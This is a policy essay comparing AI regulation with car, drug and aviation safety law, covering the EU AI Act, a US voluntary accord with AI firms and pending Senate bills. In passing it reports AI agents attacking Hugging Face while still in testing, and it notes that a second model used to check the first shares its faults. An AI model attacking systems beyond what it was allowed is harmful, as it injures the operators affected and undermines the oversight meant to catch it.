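The European Union regulates AI under a law modelled on its safety rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. The United States has no comparable law. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, and senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model. These schemes draw, often without acknowledgment, on how governments regulate cars, drugs and aircraft.

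### Cars, drugs and aircraft

The three American systems differ mainly in who has to be convinced that a product is safe, and when.

| | Cars | Drugs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker certifies that its car meets published standards | The maker runs clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the evidence justifies approval | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, the factory and each aircraft |
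| After sale | The maker reports defects, and the regulator buys cars and tests them | The maker reports serious side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies | Airlines report faults and follow approved maintenance plans |
| On failure | A recall, usually agreed with the regulator | New warnings, or withdrawal of approval | An independent board investigates, and the FAA can ground the aircraft |

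Under the car system, a developer could release a chatbot as soon as it declared that the chatbot met the standard. Under the drug system, the developer would first have to show in trials that the chatbot did more good than harm. Under the aviation system, regulators would also inspect the developer's working methods, and an outside board would investigate if somebody died.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

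In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence poor and returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this each time Merrell resubmitted it. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage on thalidomide, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

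Frances Kelsey of the FDA had no evidence that thalidomide harmed babies. None was published until late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing and shortened limbs. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). At least 17 were American, partly because Merrell had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for "research", which the law barely controlled.

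In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended automatic approval of drugs, gave the FDA control over human trials and required companies to prove that their drugs work. That last requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill about drug prices and ineffective medicines, and the thalidomide scandal got part of it passed, much as the scandal over General Motors' use of detectives helped pass the car safety law.

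The amendments could not ensure that such a disaster would never happen again, although Eguiluz and colleagues write that they did. By the 3/n rule, a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a given side effect shows only that it probably affects fewer than one in 1,000, and millions of people may then take the drug. But Kelsey's case shows why the burden of proof matters. She could keep thalidomide off the market without proving it dangerous, because Merrell had not shown it to be safe.

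### Why aircraft certification works

Aircraft certification depends on a calculation. FAA guidance accepts a fault that could destroy an airliner only if it should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. That figure came from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

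Engineers assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible faults of this kind, so each could account for a hundredth of that risk, or one in a billion.

Nobody can fly the three billion hours needed to test this, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two separate hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if no single cause can disable both. Two copies of an AI model share all their faults, and different models trained on similar text may share many, so a developer who adds a second model to check the first can't multiply their failure probabilities this way.

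The other half of the system is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't write rules or fine anybody. It has no approval decisions of its own to defend, so it can freely blame the FAA. Courts can't admit its conclusions as evidence, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA and usually avoid a penalty.

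Eguiluz and colleagues report that an air passenger's risk of a fatal crash fell from one in 25,000 departures in 1959 to one in 29 million in recent years. They credit regulation, but jet engines, radar and flight simulators improved over the same period, so these figures, like those for the long fall in car deaths, don't show how much of the drop was due to regulation.

AI has no equivalent of aviation's investigation board. The UK AI Security Institute investigated an incident in its own test, and METR's work on the Hugging Face attack covered a company that could choose which outsiders to let in. The board is probably the easiest part of aviation's system to copy, because it can start work before people agree on what makes a model safe.

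### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It classifies other uses as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing, along with AI that serves as a safety part in some products, such as medical devices. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. The Act places few or no new requirements on most other AI, such as spam filters.

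Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must look for ways the software could cause harm, check its training data for bias, keep automatic logs and design the software so that a person can overrule it. The company then does its own conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the Act's requirements. It signs a declaration, registers the product in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Outside bodies check some face-recognition systems and products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the Act is therefore closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own products, than to the EU's, in which authorities approve each car model before it is sold.

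The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail with harmonised standards. A company doesn't have to follow these standards, but if it does, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standards cover.

After selling a product, the company must monitor it and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. The authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the product.

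Much of this does not yet apply. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they were late, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act to give companies more time to comply.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Original bans | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
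| Telling people they are talking to a machine | Since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

### Why general-purpose models have separate rules

EU product law starts from a product's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for such models. Lawmakers added them later, under growing pressure after ChatGPT became popular.

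The duties fall on the model's developer, whatever people use the model for. Developers must document the model, give other companies what they need to build on it safely, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For 200 billion parameters and five trillion tokens:

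6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴

That is below the line, but training the same model on ten trillion tokens would put it above.

The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The model doesn't need a CE mark, a conformity assessment or approval before release. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more, and order it to withdraw a model.

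The training-compute threshold is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger. A car standard limits something that injures people, such as how far the steering column moves in a crash. The number of operations measures the size of a training run, and a smaller model could still be worse than a larger one at talking to a suicidal teenager. The threshold does exempt most small developers from the strictest duties.

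### Do rights fit into product law?

The AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* that product safety methods are poorly suited to protecting rights.

Hiring software shows the difficulty of writing technical standards to protect rights. Just as an engineer can decide how much force a seat belt must withstand, a standards committee might say that software may reject women at most 5 percent more often than men. But a woman whom the software rejected because of her sex has a legal complaint even if the product stays within that limit. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that private standards bodies, which have little experience with rights, would end up making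 such choices.

A Dutch case points the same way. The government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. Greater accuracy alone would not have cured that. (Eguiluz and colleagues write that the case led to the government's resignation, but the cabinet fell over a separate scandal about childcare benefits.)

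The Act goes beyond ordinary product law. Public bodies must assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before using them, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions. But the Act gives no right to damages, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover discrimination on its own. A rejected applicant would have to rely on older equality law. That seems tolerable as long as nobody takes a CE mark as proof that the software treated her fairly.

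### The American position in December 2026

The United States has moved towards checking models before release, but mostly by agreement. In June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a 30-day review of powerful models before public release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and he put off signing it after companies and investors objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Kelsey's objections held up thalidomide for about 14 months before evidence of birth defects appeared, so the drug would have gone on sale if she had had 90 days and no way to restart the review period.

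On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

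*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They promised only to "aim" for a meeting of their board committees by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

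The accord is weaker than self-certification for cars, where the government writes the standards, because each company sets its own standards and hires its own auditor. The administration's task force told the labs in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord itself provides no penalty for a company that fails to report them.

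A Senate bill under negotiation would go much further, giving developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) also reports that states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. A later version under discussion would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

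As with the Hawley-Murphy bill, somebody would have to decide what "reasonable" means for AI. The power to block models may work in the opposite way from drug approval. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but if the government has to act to stop a model, the model is released whenever officials are slow, short of staff or unsure. When the talks leaked, the senators had not settled how the power would work, and they also disagreed about who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

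By the end of September the talks had stalled. The Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said it could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, has since published her own framework, according to Law360. Solender describes other proposals, including a bill to require an off switch that a person can operate. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety rules for AI, but AI bills were still pending in December. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Trump has said that existing powers are enough, so he may not sign a bill that does pass.

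Amodei set out his own plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The 60-day waiting period is unusual because it does not depend on a sale. Its closest precedent is the part of the 1962 drug law that gave the FDA control over drug trials, after Merrell had distributed thalidomide in what it called research. The waiting period would cover some of the danger that product liability misses. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. But it would be useful only if evaluators know what to look for and someone can extend the wait when they find it.

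### What went wrong under the older systems

Critics of premarket approval say that it keeps useful products from people who need them. Sam Peltzman, the economist who doubted the benefits of car standards, found in 1973 that about 40 new drugs a year reached Americans before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Some of the missing drugs were no loss, since the FDA found that 1,051 of the 3,443 older products it reviewed for effectiveness did not work. But some people did die because of delays, and a regulator has a reason to be too cautious, because the public sees the victims of a bad drug and rarely hears of people who died waiting for a good one.

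The heart drug practolol shows how hard the losses are to count. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But doctors in Britain, where it was already on sale, then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

Delaying an AI model's release by 90 days would usually do less harm than delaying a drug. A patient may have no other treatment, but ChatGPT's users would still have the previous model. The delay would do more harm if the new model could find security holes that attackers were already using.

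Another danger is that large companies end up running the system meant to control them. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. A fault in a single sensor could make the plane's software push the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis suggested that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let the planes keep flying. Boeing later admitted that its staff had deceived the FAA about the software.

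The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because they knew the aircraft best, and an AI regulator would be tempted to rely on the labs for the same reason. David Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would gain from rules its rivals can't afford to follow. There is some evidence for this worry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House discussed its rules for advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other big companies in August but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs. Publishing the rules and applying the costly ones only to the largest models would reduce the problem, but letting the large labs police themselves would not.

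Standards can also fall behind the technology. Headlights that dim only the part of the beam facing another driver were on European roads for about a decade while an old American standard effectively ruled them out. Toyota asked for a change in 2013, and NHTSA made it in 2022. The EU has the opposite problem with AI, since it passed the law first and is still waiting for the standards. Eguiluz and colleagues connect both problems to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. They think adaptable rules can address this, and point to the AI Act's "sandboxes", in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision.

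OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for a federal system, arguing that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. The blueprint's main requirements include outside audits and comparable safety reports. But auditors can't certify much until there is agreement on what to measure, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements depend on groundwork the blueprint doesn't spell out.

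The most serious objection to both the CE mark and the accord is that enforcement is weak. The French company PIP sold breast implants with a CE mark after a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid this during inspections it knew about in advance. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants by the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that an assessor like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, unless it had evidence that something was wrong.

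PIP paid the firm that assessed it, and under the accord each AI company will likewise hire its own auditor. The accord's published deadlines don't require that auditors be able to arrive unannounced, see the training records or report to the government. An auditor who could do those things would be much more useful than one who only reads what the company provides.

### How the nuclear comparison changes the remedy

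*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their proposals depend heavily on which part of that history they use. Writers who start from nuclear weapons tend to propose treaties, an international inspection agency or limits on advanced chips, which they treat rather like uranium. Those who start from nuclear power stations propose measures much closer to product law: domestic regulators, incident reports, insurance and a requirement that developers show certain risks are below a set limit.

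After the July attack on Hugging Face, someone who compares AI to cars would ask for a recall, and someone who compares it to aircraft would send investigators. Someone who compares it to the atomic bomb would worry about a rival country stealing the model and might want to keep the details secret, which would hinder the investigators.

Hatz also describes limits to the uranium comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and uranium has no equivalent of model weights that anyone can copy once a developer publishes them. She argues that the comparison still has uses. People can learn from it what to avoid, as with the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The comparison can also make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

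That is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that any particular remedy would work. The review also excluded works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without closely examining a nuclear case or theory, so its sample probably over-represents people who find the comparison useful.

Comparing AI with consumer products biases the discussion toward release, because product law usually applies to products that are sold. Trump's 30-day review and the Senate's power to block both apply before a model's release. As reported, neither would stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build its successor, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to stop.
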